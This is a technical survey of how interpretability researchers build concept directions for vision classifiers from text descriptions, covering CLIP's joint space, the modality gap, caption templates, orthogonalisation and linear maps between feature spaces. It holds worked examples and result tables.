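# Defining concept directions for vision models from text

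## Concept directions and joint image-text spaces

A concept direction is a vector inside a vision model that represents something a person can name, such as "striped" or "pacemaker". Interpretability researchers use these vectors to check what a classifier responds to. For instance, a hospital may want to know whether its chest X-ray model detects a collapsed lung or only the tubes that doctors often insert to treat it.

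The established way to compute a concept direction uses images labelled as showing the concept or not. Since about 2022, researchers have also computed concept directions from written descriptions, using a model trained to match images with captions. The best known such model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. The target model, which is the one the researchers want to explain, need not have been trained on any text.

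### Features and the final layer

An image classifier usually splits into two parts. An encoder turns the pixels of an image x into a list of numbers f(x), the features, and a final linear layer, the head, turns the features into one score per class. In a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many of these studies use as a test model, the list has 2,048 entries. The score for class k, known as its logit, is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

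h_k(f(x)) = w_k · f(x) + b_k

The encoder maps every image to a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the head can only draw flat boundaries there. The encoder therefore has to produce features that flat boundaries can separate by class. It is not trained to do the same for concepts such as stripes or wing colour. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks nevertheless represent such concepts as directions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) takes this assumption as its starting point.

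It holds only roughly. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used linear probes to read bird attributes from an ordinary species classifier and got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for networks they trained directly on the attributes.

To compare two vectors, most of this work uses cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

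cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. Length doesn't affect it, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a similarity of 1. This is useful here because feature vectors in different models can differ a lot in length.

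### A direction from example images

The standard method for finding a concept direction comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For stripes, an analyst collects a set of striped images (about 30 from a search engine in some of the paper's experiments) and a set of random ones. The analyst runs both sets through the target model, records the features at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of features apart. The concept direction is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues named it a concept activation vector (CAV), and much of the literature uses that name.

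Some later work skips the classifier and subtracts the mean features of one set from those of the other. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes this method as faster and more stable under small perturbations.

A direction computed this way captures whatever the example images have in common, which may not be what the analyst intended. Kim and colleagues made a direction for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes by cosine similarity. The top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the example images included suits and ties. A more basic problem, they note, is that even randomly chosen images yield a vector, since the classifier will find some boundary. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and keep the concept only if the results are consistent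 across runs.

Having a direction for "striped" does not yet say whether the zebra class depends on it. For that, Kim and colleagues take the directional derivative, the rate at which the class logit changes as the features move along the direction. For a concept direction v of length 1 it is

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(f(x) + εv) − h_k(f(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

where ∇h_k is the gradient of the logit with respect to the features.

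Suppose a network has two features, z₁ and z₂, and its zebra logit is 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5. The gradient is (2, −1). If the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), the directional derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. An image with features (1, 1) has a zebra logit of 1.5. Moving its features by 0.1 along the direction gives (1.06, 1.08) and a logit of 1.54, a rise of 0.04, which equals 0.1 × 0.4. A concept with direction (0, 1) would have a derivative of −1, so adding it would lower the zebra logit.

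In this example, the gradient is the same for every image because the head is linear. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses this property to compute a class's sensitivity to a concept from the model's weights alone at the last layer before the logits. At earlier layers, the gradient varies between images, so Kim and colleagues report the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive, which they call the TCAV score. With a linear head, that share can only be 0 or 1, so the size of the derivative is more informative.

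### Images and captions in one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection to a shared space, called the joint space, where image and text vectors have the same number of dimensions and can be compared directly. In this literature, "vision-language models" are models with this design, including later ones such as SigLIP and the medical BiomedCLIP.

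The training works by contrast. Take a batch of N images with their N captions and compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, N × N numbers in all. Training pushes up the N similarities that belong to true pairs and pushes down the other N² − N. In detail, if a_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, the model's probability of picking the right caption for image i is

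P_i = exp(a_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(a_ij / τ)

and the loss is the average of −log P_i, together with the same quantity for picking the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the correct caption competed with more than 32,000 wrong ones. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences count. It ended up at about 0.01 in CLIP, and at that value a caption with a similarity of 0.30 is about 150 times as probable as one with 0.25. Absolute similarities in CLIP are therefore not very meaningful, but small gaps between them are.

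A model trained like this can classify images into categories for which it has seen no labelled examples. The user writes a short text for each class ("a photo of a zebra"), encodes the texts, and assigns each image to the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

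Radford and colleagues point out that comparing an image vector with a set of text vectors is the same computation as applying a linear classifier with the text vectors as its weights. The text encoder therefore generates a classifier's weights from words. A concept activation vector is also the weight vector of a linear classifier, so within CLIP's own space, the text vector for "striped" can replace a direction learned from example images. Defining the concept then requires one sentence instead of a folder of images.

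Radford and colleagues tested how well text substitutes for labelled images by estimating how many images per class a classifier trained on CLIP's features needs to match one made from text. The median across their datasets was 5.4, but the estimates ranged from less than one image to 184. The text-made classifiers did badly on specialised material, such as satellite photographs and slides of lymph node tumours, and on counting objects. These figures are only a rough guide to single concepts like "striped", because they concern whole sets of classes.

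Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space. They called the offset between the regions' centres the modality gap. A caption can still be closer to its own image than to any other image, which is all that classification needs, but its vector does not lie where a matching image's vector would.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights, which place the two encoders' outputs in different narrow cones, and to a loss that then keeps them apart. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed the first factor by giving two image encoders identical starting weights. They trained the encoders to match altered views of the same handwritten digits. At a low temperature,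 the two sets of vectors overlapped at the start and separated immediately afterwards, so the loss can evidently create a gap by itself.

### From CLIP to other vision models

Most classifiers that people want to explain are not CLIP and have no text encoder that could replace labelled images. The method of Kim and colleagues needs a new set of these images for every new concept. In *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) found that example-based directions were of low quality on Broden, a collection of images with concept labels, when there were few training images per concept. In medicine, labels are expensive because they have to come from clinicians.

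One also cannot use CLIP's text vector directly inside the other model. In commonly used versions of CLIP, the joint space has 512 dimensions, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the dot product between the two vectors is undefined. Even if the vectors had the same length, the tenth entry in one would have nothing to do with the tenth entry in the other.

The first studies to use text vectors as concept directions avoided this problem by using CLIP for both text and images. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) encoded words such as "stripes" with CLIP's text encoder and used the resulting vectors as directions for CLIP's image features. They tested these directions in a concept bottleneck model, as several later studies did. Such a model first scores an image on a list of human-chosen concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. The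 post-hoc kind leaves an already trained encoder unchanged and adds only the step from features to concept scores and a small classifier.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CLIP without a bottleneck reached 70.1% accuracy. A bottleneck with directions from labelled images reached 52.0%, and one with directions from text reached 60.0%. The text version used 527 concepts and the image version only 170, so the higher accuracy may not come only from using text. Adding the extra concepts took almost no extra effort, however, which is a practical advantage of text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warned that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma.

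A year later, *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei et al., 2023) extended this approach to other vision models. It showed that a single linear layer could map the features of many different models into CLIP's space, where they could be compared with text vectors. Models trained only on ImageNet could then classify images by text. In a few cases, most notably colour recognition, they were more accurate than the CLIP model whose text encoder they used.

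Two methods from 2024 define the concept direction in the target model. TextCAVs, by Nicolson and colleagues, translates the text vector into the target model's feature space and takes the directional derivative along it. It is meant to explain the existing classifier, whereas Moayeri and colleagues had mostly used text to make a model classify in new ways. LG-CAV, by Huang and colleagues, needs no translation between the spaces because it uses CLIP to score each image in a pool for the concept, then trains a vector in the target model to reproduce the scores.

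Both ideas are still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) reuses the linear layer of Moayeri and colleagues. Canizales and colleagues also use it, to find which concepts they can erase from an image's features without changing the prediction. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) fits directions to a vision-language model's scores, here inside models that take both images and text as input.

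Much of the 2026 work is about faithfulness, meaning whether a text-defined direction reflects what the classifier does. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) argue that a text can fit an image, as measured by similarity in CLIP's space, even if the classifier didn't use what the text describes. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, older methods produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which would suit many birds. Yamauchi et al.'s method ranked candidate texts by their directional derivative on the brambling logit and produced "orange mottled plumage". It also does best on their own directional score, which is expected because it selects texts by the same quantity.

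Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built bottlenecks from random directions that stood for no concept and found that these could also reach competitive accuracy. This happens because enough random directions preserve most of the information in the features, and the classifier on top can recover it. The CIFAR-100 figures above are therefore weak evidence that the direction for "stripes" has anything to do with stripes.

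Schmalwasser and colleagues also examined the labels. When a vision-language model labels images for a concept, its random mistakes can cancel out in the fitted direction, but consistent mistakes do not. For example, if it reports "clouds" whenever it reports "sky", the target model's "clouds" direction will respond to clear skies.

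## Turning a description into a vector

The first step in making a text-defined direction uses only the vision-language model. An analyst writes the concept down, and the model's text encoder turns it into a vector in the joint space. One sentence is enough to produce a vector, but that vector also reflects the sentence's wording, so most studies encode the concept in many phrasings and average the vectors.

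### Captions and averaging

The phrasings come from templates with a slot for the concept. Moayeri and colleagues used seven templates from the original CLIP paper, such as "a bad photo of the {}" and "a photo of the large {}". Canizales and colleagues used about 70, which also cover drawings, cartoons, and dark or blurry photos. If p₁(c), ..., pₙ(c) are the n captions for a concept c and g is the text encoder, the text vector is

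t_c = (1/n) Σᵢ g(pᵢ(c))

Dividing t_c by its length gives a vector of length 1. For example, if two captions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.89. The normalised text vector is then (0.89, 0.45), which points halfway between the two caption vectors.

According to *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024), caption vectors are averaged because a concept has many valid captions and each gives a slightly different vector. The average keeps what the captions have in common and weakens what is peculiar to each, so it can't remove whatever marks them all as text rather than images.

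The choice between similar templates seems to matter little. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair et al., 2026) used text vectors to estimate how much classifiers depend on various concepts, and measured the rank correlation between these estimates and reference scores (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). It compared "a photo of", "a photo showing", "an image of" and the average of all three. The correlations ranged from 0.605 to 0.634 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and from 0.306 to 0.315 on COCO-Stuff, which has everyday objects and scenes. The average ranked first on COCO-Stuff but third on CelebA.

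These three templates are nearly synonymous, so the test doesn't cover larger changes in wording. Researchers usually make such changes by hand to suit the concept. Moayeri and colleagues wrote "a swatch of the color {}" for colours and "a photo of something with {} texture" for textures, without trying to optimise either. For faces, Tokas and colleagues changed "blond hair" to "a person with blond hair".

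The vector for a context such as "in a tree" should not depend on which object is in the tree. Moayeri and colleagues therefore combined each of their seven templates with each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, producing captions such as "a bad photo of the lobster in a tree". Averaging all 7,000 vectors dilutes any one object and leaves the context. The researchers got similar results by writing "object" in place of the class name, so the simpler version is a reasonable place to start, though encoding the full set of captions takes only seconds.

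### Lists of candidate concepts

An analyst who doesn't know what a classifier relies on needs a list of concepts to try. Canizales and colleagues call the choice of list an open problem. Some researchers take the concepts from labelled datasets, and others ask a language model. In specialised fields, researchers have also asked experts such as dermatologists and radiologists which guidelines they use. Lists from experts or language models tend to contain what people expect to matter for a class, so they can miss an unexpected shortcut.

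A general dictionary is less likely to have this problem, but it is long and repetitive. Canizales and colleagues started from the roughly 13,000 most frequent words in the captions of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They kept only words that also appear in a lexicon of well-defined meanings, which removed words like "the" and "in". When the text vectors of two words had a cosine similarity above 0.9, they dropped the less frequent word. They also dropped words too similar to the class names, because saying that a classifier recognises trucks by the concept "truck" explains little. About 1,500 concepts remained.

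The 0.9 cut-off compares texts with texts. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross the Gap* that CLIP's training never does this. Suppose two captions describe the same image equally well, each with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it. Each caption is then at an angle of about 73° to the image, and the angle between the captions could be anything from 0° to about 145°. The loss doesn't directly require synonyms to be close together.

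The similarities are still informative, but less so than they could be. Mistretta and colleagues used one caption of an image to search for its other captions. They then repeated the search, replacing the query's text vector with an image-encoder output that they had optimised to resemble it. For the smaller CLIP model they tested, mean average precision, which measures how high the right captions rank, rose from 37.7 to 40.6. The cut-off is therefore good enough for thinning out a list, but an analyst should check the dropped pairs before relying on it.

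To decide how many concepts to keep, Canizales and colleagues erase every concept on the list from an image's features at once and check whether the prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same for too many images, the list is too short and lacks something the classifier uses. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones. In a joint space with 512 dimensions, any 512 linearly independent vectors span the whole space, so erasing all of them leaves nothing to make a prediction from, whatever they stand for.

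### Compound phrases and negation

Short compound phrases can work well. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted ImageNet images by similarity to "red food", the American lobster was among the top classes, and within that class the uncooked lobsters came last. Longer descriptions gave them worse results in image search. Some words had much more influence on the text vector than others, and "not" often had little effect. They observed this but did not measure how often it happens.

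Their solution is to encode each part separately and combine the scores afterwards. For "a dog on the beach at sunset", they make three text vectors and keep the images that score unusually high on all three. If s_c(x) is the similarity of image x to concept c, with mean m_c and standard deviation σ_c over the image collection, the conditions are

wanted concept: s_c(x) ≥ m_c + kσ_c
unwanted concept: s_c(x) ≤ m_c − kσ_c

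The analyst chooses k for each concept, typically 3 for a wanted one. To find orange cats that are not indoors, the analyst treats "indoors" as an unwanted concept instead of giving the word "not" to the text encoder. Measuring from each concept's own mean also avoids relying on CLIP's absolute similarities.

Mangal and colleagues likewise put "and" and "not" in formal logic rules rather than in the text. One rule is that whenever a classifier predicts "truck", the image should score higher on "wheels" than on "ears". An image counts as having a concept if it scores higher on that concept than on every concept in a set of irrelevant ones.

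Both solutions give a rule for selecting images, but a directional derivative requires a single vector. Negation is easy to handle because the derivative along the reverse of the "indoors" direction is minus the derivative along "indoors", so "not indoors" doesn't need a separate vector. There is no equally simple fix for "dog and beach".

Phrases that attach a property to one of several objects are harder still. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with two objects. For each scene, CLIP had to pick the right caption from two by cosine similarity, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. Its accuracy on three datasets was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.50, so in effect it matched images to an unordered bag of words.

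Both encoders' outputs contain information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the colour of a given object and tested them on colour-object combinations absent from the training data. With eight colours to choose from, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors. In another test, the researchers placed a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on the image vectors detected it with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while comparing the image vectors with captions did no better than chance.

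So both encoders store the pairing, but in ways that don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore multiplied the text vectors by a matrix trained on correct and swapped captions, leaving CLIP unchanged. On held-out examples from the simplest dataset, accuracy in choosing the correct caption rose from 0.58 to 0.95. The gains were smaller on real photographs. In SugarCrepe, a benchmark of subtly wrong captions, accuracy on swapped words rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The corrected vectors were slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

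An uncorrected text vector for "red sphere" may therefore respond to any scene with something red and something spherical. This matters less for "red food", where there is usually one main object. The matrix is an option when attributes must be matched to the right objects, but it needs training captions, and Koishigarina and colleagues did not test it on negation.

### Measuring and correcting the modality gap

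Good wording does not remove the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of about 0.82 between the mean image vector μ_img and the mean text vector μ_txt for the B/32 version of CLIP on COCO. All the image and text vectors have length 1, so the maximum distance between any two is 2.

Tokas and colleagues show how the offset affects scores. They treat a text vector as the mean text vector plus a part d that is specific to the concept, and an image vector as the mean image vector plus a part x that is specific to the image. Their dot product is

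(μ_txt + d) · (μ_img + x) = d · x + d · μ_img + μ_txt · μ_img + μ_txt · x

Only d · x measures whether the image shows the concept. When an analyst ranks images by a single concept, the second and third terms are the same for every image, so they don't affect the ranking. The last term varies between images but doesn't depend on the concept. It is larger for images that resemble text vectors in general. Subtracting μ_txt from the text vector removes it.

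Subtracting the mean text vector can correct the order in which images rank. Suppose the mean text vector is (0, 0.8) and the text vector for "dog" is (0.2, 0.8), so their difference d is (0.2, 0). Of two images at (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.2), the first lies further along d and should rank higher. But the dot products with the original "dog" vector are 0.16 for the first image and 0.28 for the second, which puts the second on top. The dot products with d are 0.16 and 0.12, which puts the first on top.

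Both corrected scores still contain d · μ_img, which is 0.1 here. That term differs between concepts, so it can distort a comparison of "wheels" with "ears" in the same image. Canizales and colleagues remove it by centring both sides:

text: (t_c − μ_txt) / ‖t_c − μ_txt‖
image: (z − μ_img) / ‖z − μ_img‖

Here z is the image vector. They compute μ_txt from the 13,000 COCO words and μ_img from the images of the datasets they study, so the scores are relative to those images. If every picture in a dataset were outdoors, subtracting μ_img would remove most of the "outdoors" signal.

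Centring assumes that the gap is a constant offset, which is only partly true. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied six vision-language models using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break each vector down into a sum of a few components. They encouraged it to use the same components for an image and its caption. Most components occurred in both images and texts. A few strong ones occurred almost only in one or the other, and behaved much like constant offsets. Other single-modality components represented actual content, such as cropping artefacts in images or patterns of names in text.

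Removing all the single-modality components made the image and text vectors overlap, whereas shifting the means together left them clearly separate because the content that varies within each modality remained. The removal barely reduced retrieval performance in five of the models but reduced it more in the smaller of the two original CLIP models. However, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured all this on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which captured only about 74% to 89% of the variance in the original vectors.

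The same study tried adding a text vector to an image vector, much as an analyst does when moving features along a text-defined direction. Adding the text "is not red but blue" to a picture of a ruby, for example, should lead towards a sapphire. The sums mostly fell outside the region where image vectors lie, though using only the shared components of the text brought them closer to it. This is a concern when explaining a classifier, because its response to features that no image produces may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

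The gap can also be closed by training. Mistretta and colleagues did this by fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.01, but mean average precision in image search across five datasets was 27.0, compared with 39.3 for a model fine-tuned at the usual temperature. The theoretical analysis in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the gap is so persistent. It shows that, for very large batches, the loss contains a term that falls as the overall distributions of image and text vectors move apart. Matching each image with its caption does not cancel this term. For someone working with an existing model, correcting the vectors afterwards is more practical.

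### Separating entangled concepts

Text vectors can also be too close to one another. Tokas and colleagues give the example of "baldness" and "male", whose vectors may be similar because of biases in the vision-language model. A high score for one could then be due to the other. To separate them, they use Löwdin orthogonalisation, which turns all the vectors on a list until each is at right angles to every other. With the text vectors as the columns of a matrix V, it computes

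S = VᵀV, V* = V S^(−1/2)

The entries of S are the dot products between the concept vectors. The columns of V* are perpendicular and have length 1, because V*ᵀV* = S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) is the identity matrix.

Löwdin's method makes a set of vectors perpendicular while keeping them as close overall as possible to the originals. For example, two vectors v₁ and v₂ of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 60° apart. The method turns each outwards by 15°, so v₁ becomes 1.115v₁ − 0.299v₂ and v₂ becomes 1.115v₂ − 0.299v₁. The order of the concepts doesn't affect this result, whereas subtracting from v₂ its component along v₁ would turn v₂ by the full 30° and leave v₁ unchanged, so the result would depend on which concept came first.

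The method has drawbacks. It separates concepts that are similar for good reason, such as "beard" and "moustache", just as it separates "baldness" and "male". A concept's vector also changes whenever the analyst adds another concept to the list. A space with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 perpendicular vectors, so the method can't handle a list of 1,500 concepts.

### When the corrections help

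Tokas and colleagues tested both corrections with four vision-language models, including OpenCLIP-H, an openly released model similar to CLIP. As in the template test, the numbers are rank correlations with the reference scores. They cover only one type of classifier, a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Vision-language model | No correction | Mean text vector subtracted | Orthogonalised | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
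| CelebA | SigLIP | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.613 | 0.615 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.409 | 0.371 | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| CelebA | OpenCLIP-H | 0.186 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 0.354 |
| CelebA | Perception | 0.544 | 0.573 | 0.544 | 0.498 |
| COCO-Stuff | SigLIP | 0.274 | 0.300 | 0.318 | 0.315 |
| COCO-Stuff | CLIP | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.322 |
| COCO-Stuff | OpenCLIP-H | 0.156 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.180 |
| COCO-Stuff | Perception | 0.192 | 0.245 | 0.226 | 0.223 |

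Subtracting the mean text vector is safer than orthogonalisation. It clearly lowered the correlation in only one of eight cases, CLIP on faces, and the loss there was small. Orthogonalising after the subtraction made the result worse in five of eight cases. It helped SigLIP on both datasets but lowered CLIP's correlation on faces from 0.371 to 0.237. It isn't clear why CLIP does so badly there.

Many of the differences are only a few hundredths, and the correlations test the vectors only indirectly, because they also depend on how well the method finds and masks each concept in the images. The choice of vision-language model can matter more than either correction. On faces, SigLIP without any correction scored 0.525, well above CLIP's best result of 0.409, while on COCO-Stuff the two models' best results were nearly equal. Tokas and colleagues recommend SigLIP with both corrections. With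 another model, it makes sense to subtract the mean first and orthogonalise only if a test on labelled images shows that it helps.

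## Fitting a linear map between the two models

To use a text vector with a target model, researchers run the same images through that model and the vision-language model and fit a linear map between the two sets of vectors. The map can run from the target model to CLIP or the reverse. The choice affects the explanation as well as its accuracy, because the same text vector can give a different concept direction in each case.

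### From the target model to CLIP

Moayeri and colleagues map the target model's features into CLIP's space. If f(x) is the target model's feature vector for an image x and e(x) is CLIP's vector for the same image, they choose a matrix W and a vector b that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖W f(xᵢ) + b − e(xᵢ)‖²

over N images. This is ordinary least squares. For a ResNet-50 and a joint space with 512 dimensions, W has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, and each row predicts one entry of CLIP's vector from all the target model's features. The fit needs no labels and no captions.

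The map is linear so that it changes the content of the features as little as possible. A more flexible map could compute a concept from features that don't represent it in any simple way. The analyst would then credit the target model with something the map had learned.

For their work with text, Moayeri and colleagues used the B/16 version of CLIP and fitted the map on ImageNet's training images. They judged maps between many pairs of models on ImageNet's test images. One of their measures is R², the share of the variance in the destination model's vectors that the map predicts:

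R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖W f(xᵢ) + b − e(xᵢ)‖² / Σᵢ ‖e(xᵢ) − ē‖²

where ē is the mean of the vectors e(xᵢ). It was above 0.6 in many cases, and higher for models with similar architectures or training methods. Their other measure, retained accuracy, tests whether the destination model's classification head still works on the mapped features. If that model classifies 75% of images correctly from its own features and 60% from mapped ones, the retained accuracy is 60/75 = 0.8.

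Neither number measures how well the map preserves a particular concept. A rare concept such as "pacemaker" contributes little to the total variance, so a map with an R² of 0.8 could still miss it. An analyst can check this by computing R² for the concept's score alone, comparing t · (W f(x) + b) with t · e(x) on images held out from the fit. Retained accuracy can also overstate how closely the mapped features match the other model's own. When features from some vision transformers were mapped into another model's space, that model's head classified images more accurately with them than with its own features. The two sets of features must therefore have differed, so high retained accuracy doesn't prove a close match.

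About a fifth of ImageNet's training images, or images from about a third of its classes, were enough to fit a map with nearly the full accuracy. That test mapped features to a ResNet-50 trained without labels, so the figures may differ for CLIP. The fit took about six passes through the data. Moayeri and colleagues first had to rescale each model's features to a common variance, because some models' features vary so little that rounding errors degrade the fit.

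### From CLIP to the target model

To map text vectors into the target model for TextCAVs, Nicolson and colleagues train two linear layers together: h from CLIP to the target model, and g from the target model to CLIP. Only h produces concept directions, and g is there to help train it. The reconstruction loss compares the two models' vectors for the same image:

‖h(e) − f‖² + ‖g(f) − e‖²

This loss can't use text. A sentence has a vector in CLIP but none in the target model, so there is no correct value to compare h(t) with. Nicolson and colleagues therefore add a cycle loss, which sends each vector to the other space and back and compares it with itself:

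‖h(g(f)) − f‖ + ‖g(h(e)) − e‖ + ‖g(h(t)) − t‖

The last term requires only the text vector t, so the training can include sentences as well as images. For their ImageNet experiment, they trained for 20 passes over 20% of the training images. For chest X-rays, they replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP and fitted both layers on X-ray images.

The text term is a weak constraint. If h sent "striped" to where "dotted" belongs in the target model's space and vice versa, and g swapped them back, every text vector would return to where it started. The text term would then be zero even though both directions were wrong. Only the reconstruction loss, which uses images, ties h to the target model's features. The text term mainly prevents h from discarding differences between texts that rarely show up between images. Nicolson and colleagues don't compare maps trained with and without the text term, so it is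 unclear how much it helps.

Mapping from CLIP is also harder when the target model has more dimensions than CLIP. A linear map from 512 dimensions can reach at most a 512-dimensional subspace of a ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional space, and it misses any variation in the features outside that subspace. Moayeri and colleagues found that retained accuracy was lower when they mapped from CLIP to other models, and attributed this to having fewer variables to predict from. They also found that mapping text vectors into the target model was less effective than mapping the model's features to CLIP. Small vision transformers can have fewer features than CLIP's space has dimensions, in which case the map to CLIP is the harder one.

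Canizales and colleagues erase concepts in CLIP's space, so they need to map the edited vector back to the target model. They tried inverting W with the pseudoinverse, the standard substitute for an inverse when a matrix isn't square, and compared this with fitting a second regression from CLIP to the target model. As a check, they used images that show wheels but no ears, and trained a linear model on labelled images to score each concept (about 1 if present, 0 if absent).

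| Version of the features | "Wheels" score, second regression | "Wheels" score, pseudoinverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original features | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| After erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space | 0.79 | 10.61 |
| After erasing "ears" in CLIP's space | 0.84 | −0.16 |

With the pseudoinverse, erasing "wheels" raised the score more than tenfold, and erasing "ears" removed the wheels. The pseudoinverse ignores which feature vectors real images produce, so a small edit in CLIP's space can become a huge change in a direction where the target model's features hardly vary. The second regression learns from real pairs of vectors and stays in a sensible range, but its result is still unimpressive. Erasing "wheels" lowered the score by 0.13, while erasing the unrelated "ears" lowered it by 0.07, so about half of the drop may come from the mapping rather than the erasure.

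Canizales and colleagues also mapped features to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything. The score for "horns" on one set of images fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for a ResNet-18, and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19, an older network with 4,096 features at this layer. They suggest that a small non-linear network might do better, but kept the map linear. This round trip is an easy test to run before relying on a map in either direction, if labelled images are available for a few concepts.

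### Filter and pattern directions

A map from the target model to CLIP already yields a vector in the target model's space, without any reverse map. The score of mapped features against a text vector t is

t · (W f(x) + b) = (Wᵀt) · f(x) + t · b

so scoring the mapped features gives the same result as taking the dot product of the original features with Wᵀt and adding a constant. This vector has a simple interpretation. Let C_f be the covariance matrix of the target model's features and C_fe the matrix of covariances between those features and the entries of CLIP's vector. The least-squares solution is W = C_feᵀ C_f⁻¹, and therefore

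Wᵀt = C_f⁻¹ C_fe t = C_f⁻¹ cov(f, s)

where s = t · e(x) is CLIP's own score for the concept. The right-hand side is the formula for a linear probe that predicts s from the features. Fitting the whole map and then applying it to a concept thus gives exactly the vector one would get by fitting a probe to CLIP's scores for that concept on the same images. LG-CAV trains a vector on such scores directly. Wᵀt is a filter direction, meaning that its dot product with the features best predicts the score. (This holds for dot products. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the mapped vector, which differs between images.)

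The map h comes from the opposite regression, which predicts the features from CLIP's vector. Its matrix is H = C_fe C_e⁻¹, where C_e is the covariance matrix of CLIP's image vectors. Ht is the average change in the features when CLIP's vector changes by t, so it is a pattern direction.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the target model has two features, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Feature z₁ measures snow, and z₂ measures a bluish tint common in snowy photographs. CLIP's space has one dimension, which records only z₁, and the text vector for "snow" is 1.

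To predict CLIP's value from the two features, the regression needs only z₁, so W = (1, 0) and the filter direction is (1, 0). To predict the features from CLIP's value, the regression gives z₁ a coefficient of 1 and z₂ a coefficient of 0.8, because the tint tends to rise with the snow. The pattern direction is (1, 0.8). Now take a class whose logit is simply z₂. Its gradient is (0, 1), and its sensitivity to "snow" is

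filter: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0
pattern: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. The classifier ignores the snow feature, so changing that feature alone has no effect on the logit. Yet snowy photographs do get higher logits, by 0.8 on average for each unit of snow. With a linear head, the sensitivity along the pattern direction of a score s is always such a slope:

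w_k · cov(f, s) / var(s) = cov(w_k · f, s) / var(s)

The slope of a line fitted to the class's logits against the concept's scores describes an association across a set of images, so it can't by itself show that the classifier uses the concept.

The filter direction can also mislead, though the example may suggest that it is safer. The distinction comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), discussed when the weights of a predictive model can be read as information about the brain. In their example, a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates. A weight vector may not show this, since it may weight a signal only because that signal helps cancel noise.

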